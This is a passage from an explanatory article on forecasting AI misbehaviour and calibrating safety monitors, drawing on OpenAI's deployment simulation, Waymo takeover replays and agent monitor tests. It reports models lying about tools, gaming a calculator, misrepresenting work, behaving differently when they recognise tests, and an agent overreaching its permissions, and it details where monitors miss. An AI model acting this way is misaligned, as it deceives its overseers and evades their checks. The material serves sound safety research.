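| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation also predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, but the rate rose. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and had the wrong direction of change.

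The score in the registered test was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. For a forecast rate p and an observed rate k, the score per response is:

−[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]

Because k multiplies the first logarithm, a given relative error is penalised more for a common behaviour than for a rare one. Lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking therefore dominated the result. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking accounts for most of the overall deficit. Gains and losses on the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. Because so few categories decided the outcome, the test couldn't have detected a modest advantage either.

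Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. Its forecast was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their simulation. If a rate barely changes, the old rate is already a good forecast, and the bias makes the simulated forecast worse. A developer could reasonably compare the two forecasts before release and investigate categories where they disagree.

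The result against challenging prompts depends on when the researchers made the forecast. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the comparison figures. One had weakened the challenging-prompts forecast. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting them made deployment simulation look worse:

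| Version | Better than previous rate | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values are for the average score, and a low one means chance alone would rarely produce such an advantage. The forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The final result against challenging prompts has a p-value below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes.

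### Separating two causes of error

To find out how much of the error came from an unfaithful environment and how much from changed requests, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own traffic. If r stands for the measured rate, the total error is the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new prefixes, so it measures the effect of the change in requests. The second compares simulated and real responses to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. These effects can offset each other. For example, if the old prefixes double the rate and the simulator halves it, the forecast will be correct by accident.

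The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the real product, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, so such a difference is likely to show up there.

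Developers can make the full calculation only after release, since it needs the new model's own traffic. Before release, they can replay the old model on its own traffic and compare the result with its known rates. If the 5.2 → 5.2 replay produces far less calculator hacking than GPT-5.2's users experienced, the forecast for GPT-5.4 may also be too low. This check won't reveal problems specific to the new model, such as problems with a tool that the old model rarely used.

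Developers may be able to reduce errors caused by shifts in requests over time by using recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. They drew prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so shifts in requests may not explain all the variation.

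### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder than replaying an ordinary conversation, because the agent's next action often depends on files, websites and the results of earlier commands, and a session can include hundreds of tool calls. An unreleased agent acting on live systems could delete files or leak information during the test. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' outputs.

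Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. They gave the imitating model four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. This also reproduces temporary faults, such as a service that fails to respond, which the researchers say often lead to misbehaviour.
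- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on an isolated copy and return the actual output, as long as they don't need the network or anything else outside the copy.
- **A database of past commands and replies.** The simulator can look up what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can check what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

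The original session is less useful if the new agent takes a different approach from the old one. Suppose the old agent repaired a database and the new one deletes it. The original session doesn't record what happens after a deletion, so the simulator has to invent it. A monitor's developers care especially about this kind of divergence because it may be where the new agent causes harm.

To test realism, the researchers showed a language model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session, in random order, and asked it to choose the real one. Without the four aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to be additive.

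This is strong evidence that the aids work, but the 49.5% result doesn't mean the simulation is perfect. Both the simulator and the judge use GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked the kinds of mistake the simulator tends to make. A continuation that looks realistic can also lead the agent to misbehave more or less often than it would in real sessions. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the simulator and in real sessions. The rates were similar, and OpenAI describes the differences as roughly within the margin of error. For a monitor, this comparison is more important than whether a judge can spot the simulation.

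OpenAI has used the method for later releases. Its safety report on GPT-5.6 has separate sections for forecasts based on ChatGPT traffic and on internal traffic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulation as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison is harder to interpret because Astra is also less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In the study by Williams and colleagues, graders read this reasoning to judge misaligned behaviour such as deception. If the Astra graders worked the same way, some of the fall in flags could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less, rather than because it behaved better.

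### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. That change would make forecasts unreliable, along with any monitor calibrated on the test runs, because the developers would be measuring behaviour that the model shows only in tests.

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2, which wrote the responses, suspected it was being tested. They first asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was real or a test. They then searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the response.

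| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In real use, the false positives were mainly conversations in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

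All three rates were lower in simulation than in real use. One participant in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that tool errors and unexpected changes to files can make a model suspect a test even in real use. A simulation without imitated tools may contain fewer of these surprises, which could partly explain the lower rates.

The comparison was also relatively easy because GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had started itself. A new model has to continue from an older model's responses, which it might recognise as unlike its own. For agents, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can also reveal the test, and that newer models are better at noticing these inconsistencies. OpenAI therefore plans to keep checking simulated results against live use.

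Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so developers can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised tests so often. The same would apply to a simulation that the model could recognise as easily.

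### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's logs, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used the results to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

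In a companion study of five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between the failure rates estimated from WildChat and the real ones. The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 in 95% of cases. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to plan a monitor's workload. The study also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour. This suggests that a new model can show its own faults when it continues old conversations.

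The forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associated with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Conversations like these contain little of the long, tool-heavy work in which agents tend to fail.

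Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, Williams and colleagues' average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader given only a confident answer can't directly detect the model's uncertainty.

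### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a behaviour slightly more common than that would produce only one or two examples in a sample of 200,000 messages.

Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one, because it depends on recognising a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted no more than a 5% chance of overlooking any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, these assumptions give a detection limit of 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

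The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic. This supports the conclusion that none occurred more often than about 3 per 100,000, provided that the audit catches every new kind that appears ten times. The evidence for that condition is one case, calculator hacking, which was the only new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period they studied. They later found that the audit would have caught it in GPT-5.1 before release, but they call this limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common.

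A failure too rare to appear reliably in a simulation can still happen regularly after deployment. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If the product handles 100 million conversations a month, users will experience it about ten times a month. Developers could oversample risky prefixes and apply importance weights, as with rare failures in a physical simulator, but they would need to know which prefixes are risky. Williams and colleagues add that oversampling won't help if a failure depends on a new ability that people had no reason to use in the old conversations.

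### What a wrong forecast does to a monitor

The calculator-hacking error shows how much prevalence matters. Suppose a developer has a monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, both per response. If p is the prevalence, the expected share of alarms that are true is:

0.8p / [0.8p + 0.001(1 − p)]

For every 100,000 responses, the developer would expect:

| | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
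|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| True alarms | 1.4 | 8.8 | 28.2 |
| Misses | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.3% | 8.1% | 22% |

The monitor is the same in all three columns. If the forecast were right, about one alarm in 75 would be true, and the developer might decide that reviewing them isn't worth the effort. In reality, more than one in five would be true. There would also be about 20 times as many misses as expected, even though the miss rate is still 20%.

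A developer might respond to the forecast by raising the alarm threshold until half of all alarms are expected to be true. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, this would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.4 per 100,000 harmless responses. At the real prevalence, 28 per 100,000 would be enough. The developer would therefore aim for a false-alarm rate 20 times lower than necessary, and the higher threshold would almost certainly cause more misses.

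To test the forecast, the developer would need to check a sample of alarms and see how many are true. The total number of alarms is a poor guide because it would rise only from about 101 to 128 per 100,000 responses, which the developer could easily mistake for the effect of a slightly higher false-alarm rate.

Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of prevalence but did not train or calibrate a monitor on the regenerated responses. That use is an inference from their results, and it is more convincing for false alarms than for misses. A simulation of 200,000 responses would produce about 200 false alarms from this monitor, enough to estimate its false-alarm rate to within about 14%, if the harmless responses resemble those in real use.

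At the forecast rate, the same simulation would contain only three or four cases of calculator hacking, far too few to estimate a miss rate. At the real rate, it would contain about 70. Even then, if the monitor missed 14, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from roughly 12% to 31%. The few cases that a faulty simulator produces may also be unrepresentative. For example, if the simulated browser suppresses most calculator hacking, the remaining cases might come from particular kinds of request, and a threshold set on them might not suit other kinds.

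## Collecting data while people supervise the system

A faulty simulator can leave out the failures a monitor needs to learn from. In supervised operation, the system works with real roads, files and requests, and developers record what it did and when someone intervened. Because supervision prevents most accidents, these interventions are often the only evidence of danger, and developers use them to label runs.

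### Forms of supervision

Developers can give a system more or less freedom, and each arrangement leaves a different gap in the records:

| Form | Who acts | What the records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A person, while the system only proposes | Each proposal beside the person's action | The result of the proposal |
| Safety driver or test pilot | The system, until the person takes over | The run up to the takeover | What the system would have done next |
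| Approval of each action | The system, once a person agrees | Each proposed action and the answer | The result of refused actions |
| Internal use | The system, working for the developer's staff | Whole sessions, staff reports and alarms | Requests that outsiders would make |
| Small release | The system, working for selected customers | Whole sessions on more varied tasks | Close attention to each session |

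Shadow mode is the safest form, but its labels are the hardest to interpret. If the system proposes overtaking on the left and the driver stays behind, both choices may be safe. The records also don't show whether the system could recover from its own mistakes. If its steering would have made the car drift towards the kerb, the driver still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the system's next proposal starts from there.

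Approval produces a label for every command, but people who approve many commands stop reading them closely. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so an approval is weak evidence that a command was safe.

### Learning from a person's decision to stop

The simplest way to use an intervention is to treat the system's state at that moment as an example of danger. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, examined how few examples a monitor needs. Feldman also led the flight-testing study, but here the aircraft is a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. A person watches its flights and stops any that look unsafe. The method keeps the last state of each stopped flight, described by nine numbers for position, orientation and velocity, and compares new states with it:

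score = (squared distance to the nearest unsafe state) − (squared distance to the nearest safe state)

A state at a squared distance of 1 from a past failure and 4 from a safe flight scores −3. If the distances were swapped, it would score 3. Low scores indicate danger, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls to a threshold chosen by conformal prediction.

The first experiment involved no people. A simulated drone flew among obstacles its controller didn't know about, and the simulator stopped each flight on impact until the researchers had 25 collisions. The drone crashed in 52% of flights. With the monitor's threshold set to miss at most 20% of failures, the researchers ran 50 more flights, stopping any flight that set off the monitor's alarm, and none crashed. They repeated the process 20 times with new data and a range of thresholds, testing each monitor on 500 flights. The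 share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within the guaranteed limit, which at the 20% setting is 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10% of all flights.

The monitor raised fewer false alarms than versions that used only the unsafe or only the safe states. It did about as well as a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and better than a neural network trained on the same data. But with 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 26.

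In a second experiment, the drone steered by camera through a gate in a simulator built from photographs of a real room. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to make it through the gate. The team built monitors from random selections of 30 stopped and 100 safe flights and tested them on the rest. On average, the miss rate again stayed below the chosen limit. The monitors predict when this researcher would have stopped a flight, so a miss is a stopped flight that the monitor failed to flag, even though the drone might have made it through the gate.

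For the final experiment, a researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, mostly because the drone flew too close to a table or gate, or through a ladder. The team connected the alarm to a backup controller that steered the drone towards previously recorded safe flights. They wanted at most 5% of flights to end badly. Since the researcher had stopped 52% of the simulated flights, they set the permitted miss rate to 9.6% (0.52 × 0.096 ≈ 0.05). They then flew a real drone 30 times, five on each of six routes. It flew higher over the table and did not fly through the ladder.

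With the backup controller in place, the drone's risk measure never crossed the threshold in simulation. It occasionally did in the real flights, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to differences such as errors in estimating the drone's position. The real-flight results are encouraging, but they don't give a miss rate, and the researchers compared them only with simulated flights of the original controller. The labels were also easier to produce than a safety driver's would be, because someone watching a simulation can calmly stop it at the first sign of trouble, while a driver has to notice the danger, decide and react. Developers can correct for a late reaction by labelling the state a few steps before the intervention.

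### What a takeover hides

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, replays each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the takeover prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the results for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat.

The simulator starts from the car's recorded position and speed just before the takeover, and runs the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data. It then checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else. An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a crash, because other people were reacting to what the operator did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and resumes speed. The driver behind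 has no reason to brake. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the recorded driver runs into it. Waymo therefore replaces the other driver's recorded behavior with a model of how a human driver would react, and the simulated driver may brake in time.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the replay. A developer who labelled every takeover as harmful would produce a monitor that mostly predicts caution. The rest were very informative, as the full list of contacts shows. It also includes one collision from 65,000 miles without an operator:

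| Type of contact | Happened on the road | Outcome taken from the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, usually at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing, or a pedestrian or cyclist hitting the car | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover. The operators prevented the other 27. They prevented few rear-end collisions, probably because another driver hit the Waymo car from behind in nearly all of them, but they prevented almost all the collisions at an angle. Without the replays, a monitor's developers would have had fourteen examples of rear-end collisions and only one of a collision at an angle. Five of the eight most severe events also came from the replays.

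The replayed labels depend on assumptions about how other people would have acted. In the head-on case, the researchers assumed that the driver coming the wrong way late at night was impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. Their model also includes only one reaction for each driver, although real drivers in the same situation differ in how quickly they brake. Schwall and colleagues call the replays informative but not definitive.

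Running the same replay several times with different reaction times would give a more useful label. If 3 of 20 replays ended in a collision, the label would be 0.15, an estimate of the same risk that Skurka and colleagues' monitor tries to predict. The simulator still has to be accurate for those few seconds. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company uses closed courses to check details such as hard braking. It does not rely on either simulation or road driving alone to decide whether a car is ready.

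The same remedy works for a coding agent if the developers saved its files. They can restore an isolated copy from just before the refused command, let the agent continue, and see whether it causes harm or corrects itself.

### Supervisors who disagree or miss things

A cautious operator takes over earlier than a relaxed one, and either may overlook a danger. If developers combine their interventions without checking for these differences, the same behaviour can receive different labels depending on who was on duty. Developers can measure this inconsistency through double labelling, in which two people independently review the same runs.

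Feldman and colleagues propose a test for whether developers can pool two people's labels, even if the two reviewed different runs. The developers build a monitor from each person's labels, set both to catch 90% of unsafe states, and try each monitor on the states that the other person flagged. If both still catch about 90%, the developers can pool the labels. If one catches only 60%, the two people probably disagree about what counts as unsafe. The developers can then keep both monitors and raise an alarm whenever either one does, though this causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues did not try the test on people who really disagreed, because only one person labelled each set of flights in their experiments with human labels.

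Double labelling can also help estimate how many failures both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer flags 40 sessions and another flags 30, with 24 on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second reviewer's 30, or 80%. If the first reviewer finds 80% of all harmful sessions, and the 40 flags are correct, there are about 50 harmful sessions. The two lists contain 46 different sessions, so about four are missing from both. This estimate will be too low if some failures are hard for anyone to notice, since both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

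### Tasks people avoid under supervision

People may give a system different work while they are supervising it. An employee who has to approve every command might choose short tasks or keep the agent away from important files. A test pilot, by contrast, pushes the aircraft harder than an ordinary pilot would. Human takeovers also affect the rest of the run, because the system resumes from a position the human chose. Feldman and colleagues recommend starting flights from positions and speeds typical of uninterrupted operation.

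Because low-risk tasks cause little harm, any near misses they produce are worth recording. An agent that deletes the wrong temporary file may have misread its instructions in the same way as one that deletes a customer's database. When Waymo replays a takeover, it looks for near misses as well as collisions, and adds the event to a library of scenarios for testing later software.

Near misses are useful even if the supervised tasks don't exactly match everyday use. Feldman and colleagues varied how often their simulated drone started from each side of a room, which changed the obstacles it was likely to hit. They set the permitted miss rate to 5%. When at least a quarter of the flights used to build the monitor started on a given side, the miss rate stayed close to 5% however often later flights started there. When none did, the miss rate rose sharply as later flights started there more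 often. Near misses can't help with tasks that nobody tried, and these results suggest that developers should first make sure every important kind of task appears in the records and worry about the exact proportions afterwards.

### From invented failures to real incidents

Early developers of monitors for AI agents had almost no real failures to learn from. *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test AutoGPT, an open-source agent, on the open internet without a person watching every step. A second language model, GPT-3.5, served as the monitor. Just before the agent used the internet or its files, the monitor scored the action's safety from 0 to 100, and it stopped the test if the score was too low.

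The researchers had 1,965 outputs from the agent's attempts at 29 tasks. They read 100 at random, found none unsafe, and labelled all 1,965 safe. A clean sample of 100 rules out only failure rates above about 3%, so as many as 60 of those labels could have been wrong. To get examples of failure, they wrote 30 unsafe outputs and 27 irrelevant ones by hand, and replaced 30% of the agent's real outputs with them.

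On the test portion of this data, the monitor caught 98.3% of the planted outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on the 30% prevalence. These results imply a false-alarm rate of about 9%, so if only one output in 1,000 were bad, about one alarm in 94 would be correct. The 98.3% catch rate may also be too high. Naihin and colleagues had to use each of their 57 examples about ten times to fill 30% of the data, so copies of the same output probably appeared both in the test and in the data they used to choose the threshold.

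Developers have since begun to collect real incidents from their own staff's use of agents, including the 52 harmful actions in Anthropic's set. OpenAI collected incidents involving the long-running model whose internal use it had paused, and published the details in July 2026. When the model met an obstacle, it kept trying for much longer than earlier models had, sometimes in ways its users had not permitted.

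OpenAI used the records of these incidents to write new evaluations that resembled real sessions more closely in content and length. It found that improvements on these evaluations carried over to real use. It also built the whole-run monitor described earlier, which can pause a session and alert the user. The user then looks at what happened and decides whether to continue. Those decisions could become labels for later versions of the monitor, though some users will press "continue" without looking.

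Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine after its commands froze, but the attempt timed out. Labeling this session as a near miss would keep it as data for the next monitor, even though it would count as harmless if labels recorded only damage.

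This is reasonable evidence that the monitor would catch similar incidents, but weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds, because these incidents had prompted the redesign. OpenAI notes that the model did not always attempt the same action again in replays, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstructed environment differed from the original. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor can catch misbehaviour, so each situation needs to be replayed several times.

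OpenAI published neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) warned that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable. OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A developer may therefore need a working monitor before it can safely collect the data for a better one.

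### How much a clean record shows

The earlier bound for failure-free simulator runs also applies to supervised sessions. At 95% confidence it simplifies to a rule of thumb for the failure rate p after n independent sessions without a failure, in which the 3 is ln 20, rounded:

p ≤ 3/n

After 3,000 sessions without a failure, a developer can claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%. A product that handles a million sessions a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily.

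The calculation assumes that supervisors notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction q of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(qn). At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, 3,000 sessions with no noticed failures would only lower that limit to about 0.7%.

The sessions must also be independent. If a failure depends entirely on how an employee's computer is set up, 3,000 sessions by 30 employees give only 30 chances to see it. Even if no session failed, they would show only that fewer than about 10% of set-ups have the problem.

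Very rare harms require an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

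Even that figure assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they caused deaths at the human rate, measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. More common harms are easier to test for. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often.

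None of the contacts in Waymo's 6.1 million miles, real or replayed, seemed likely to cause severe injuries. This puts an upper limit of about 49 per 100 million miles on the rate of such events. That limit is 45 times the rate of deaths in human driving.

Kalra and Paddock treat driving as the only evidence, which others consider unrealistic. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons to think it safe, and that the driving should then add to that confidence. Suppose engineers believe that a system fails either once in 1,000 sessions or once in 100,000. If they start with 50% confidence in the lower rate, 1,000 sessions without a failure raise it to 73%. If they start at 90%, the same sessions raise it to 96%.

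This approach makes better use of a short test, but its conclusion depends on how well the engineers can justify their starting confidence. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove. Even 3,000 clean sessions can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, because the chance of a clean record is 97% at the first rate and 99.7% at the second.

Harmless sessions are useful for measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate. If the monitor raises an alarm on 30 of 3,000 harmless sessions, the rate is about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. Measuring its miss rate takes much longer. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, the developer would need about 50,000 sessions to collect 50 harmful ones, and supervisors would have to recognise all 50.

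## What simulated and real data each get wrong

Simulation produces failures much faster than supervised use does. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave a coding agent 128 invented tasks and recorded 142 unsafe actions in about six hours, at a cost of $16. Supervised operation would need about 142,000 sessions to match that if one in 1,000 is harmful. But the researchers had deliberately made their requests ambiguous, so a monitor's miss rate on these actions may be very different from its miss rate in ordinary work. The two sources differ in other ways too:

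| | Simulated runs | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | Low once the simulator exists | Low to record, high to review |
| Danger | None outside the simulator | Real damage if supervision fails |
| Number of failures | As many as needed, but only of kinds the simulator can produce | Few, but they include kinds nobody expected |
| Certainty of labels | High if a program can check the outcome | Lower, because reviewers often have to guess what the user wanted |
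| Match to real use | Unknown until someone compares the two | Good for the users and period recorded |
| Freshness | New runs whenever the system changes, though the scenarios can become outdated | Records come from a version already in use |
| Privacy | Few problems if the inputs are invented | Developers need consent and must protect personal details |

Reviewers can disagree even when they have all the relevant information. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent had permission to make each of 106 changes it attempted in invented office tasks. There was no clear majority for either answer in 28 cases. In the other 78, the majority matched the benchmark's own label 72 times.

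Automatic labels can be wrong as well. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked language models to find bugs in hardware designs and used a simulator to label which designs were faulty. Six of the 120 designs labeled faulty worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, those six accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss.

Privacy sometimes rules out real data. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes tests that used invented financial audit documents because experiments on clients' records are not permitted. Requiring consent can make a sample less representative. When Anthropic compared its monitor with human approval in real coding sessions, it used only accounts that had opted in to data use, and those users may not be typical.

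### One monitor with very different miss rates

Anthropic's tests of its monitor for Claude Code gave very different results on real and synthetic data. The monitor missed 17% of the 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft, such as uploading confidential data or hiding a password in a web address.

These rates differ in precision. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.4% to 7.3% for the miss rate on data theft, and 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions. The interval for the 9 misses in 52 real actions is much wider, roughly 9% to 30%, and any true miss rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. At the lower limit, 9.4%, the monitor would miss 4.9 of 52 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so nine misses would be about two standard deviations above the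 average. At the upper limit, 29.7%, the average would be 15.4 with a standard deviation of 3.3, and nine would be about two standard deviations below it.

The synthetic figure is more precise, but it measures how often the monitor misses data theft, not overreaching. The monitor missed overreaching mostly because it misjudged the user's consent. Consent is rarely in doubt with data theft, because a user who asks for a bug fix has plainly not agreed to send passwords to an unknown website. If the 5.7% rate applied to overreaching too, the monitor would have missed about three of the 52 actions, and the chance of nine or more misses would be below 1%. Testing it on another 10,000 synthetic thefts would not improve the estimate for overreaching.

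The synthetic set was still useful for comparing versions of the monitor. Adding the slower second pass raised the miss rate on synthetic theft from 1.8% to 5.7%, roughly the same proportional increase as on real overreaching, so the large increase would have been visible from the synthetic data alone.

The real set contains no harm that everyone overlooked, because someone had to refuse each of its 52 actions or flag it later. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the monitor missed 6 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused (4%) and 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%). A developer who collected only the refused commands would have estimated a miss rate of 4%, when the rate for all the commands was 11%. The bias may be smaller in the set of 52, since some of those actions came from later review. But the study suggests that people and the monitor tend to notice the same dangers,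 which makes the monitor look better on data labelled by people.

Ji and colleagues tested the same product independently. Their tasks asked the agent to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how explicit the request was, how many items it could refer to, and whether a mistake would affect other people. One version named the exact job to cancel, while another mentioned only that a stale job "could use attention". For each task, the researchers listed the items the agent was allowed to change. A language model used these lists to label 253 actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

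The product allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones. It lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the monitor, since programmers can usually review and undo such edits, and this accounts for 51 of the misses. The monitor itself missed 64 of the remaining 91 unsafe actions, or 70%, and its false-alarm rate was 32%.

The simulation may have made unsafe edits more common than they would be in practice. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited a list of them in the project folder, and the simulator treated this as deleting the files. In a real cloud service, editing a local list would usually delete nothing. The test still revealed a gap in the product's protection, because some projects keep live settings in files that the agent can edit without a check.

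Across five collections of harmful actions, the published miss rates range from under 6% to 70%:

| Harmful actions | Where they came from | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 cases of overreaching | Real sessions | 17% |
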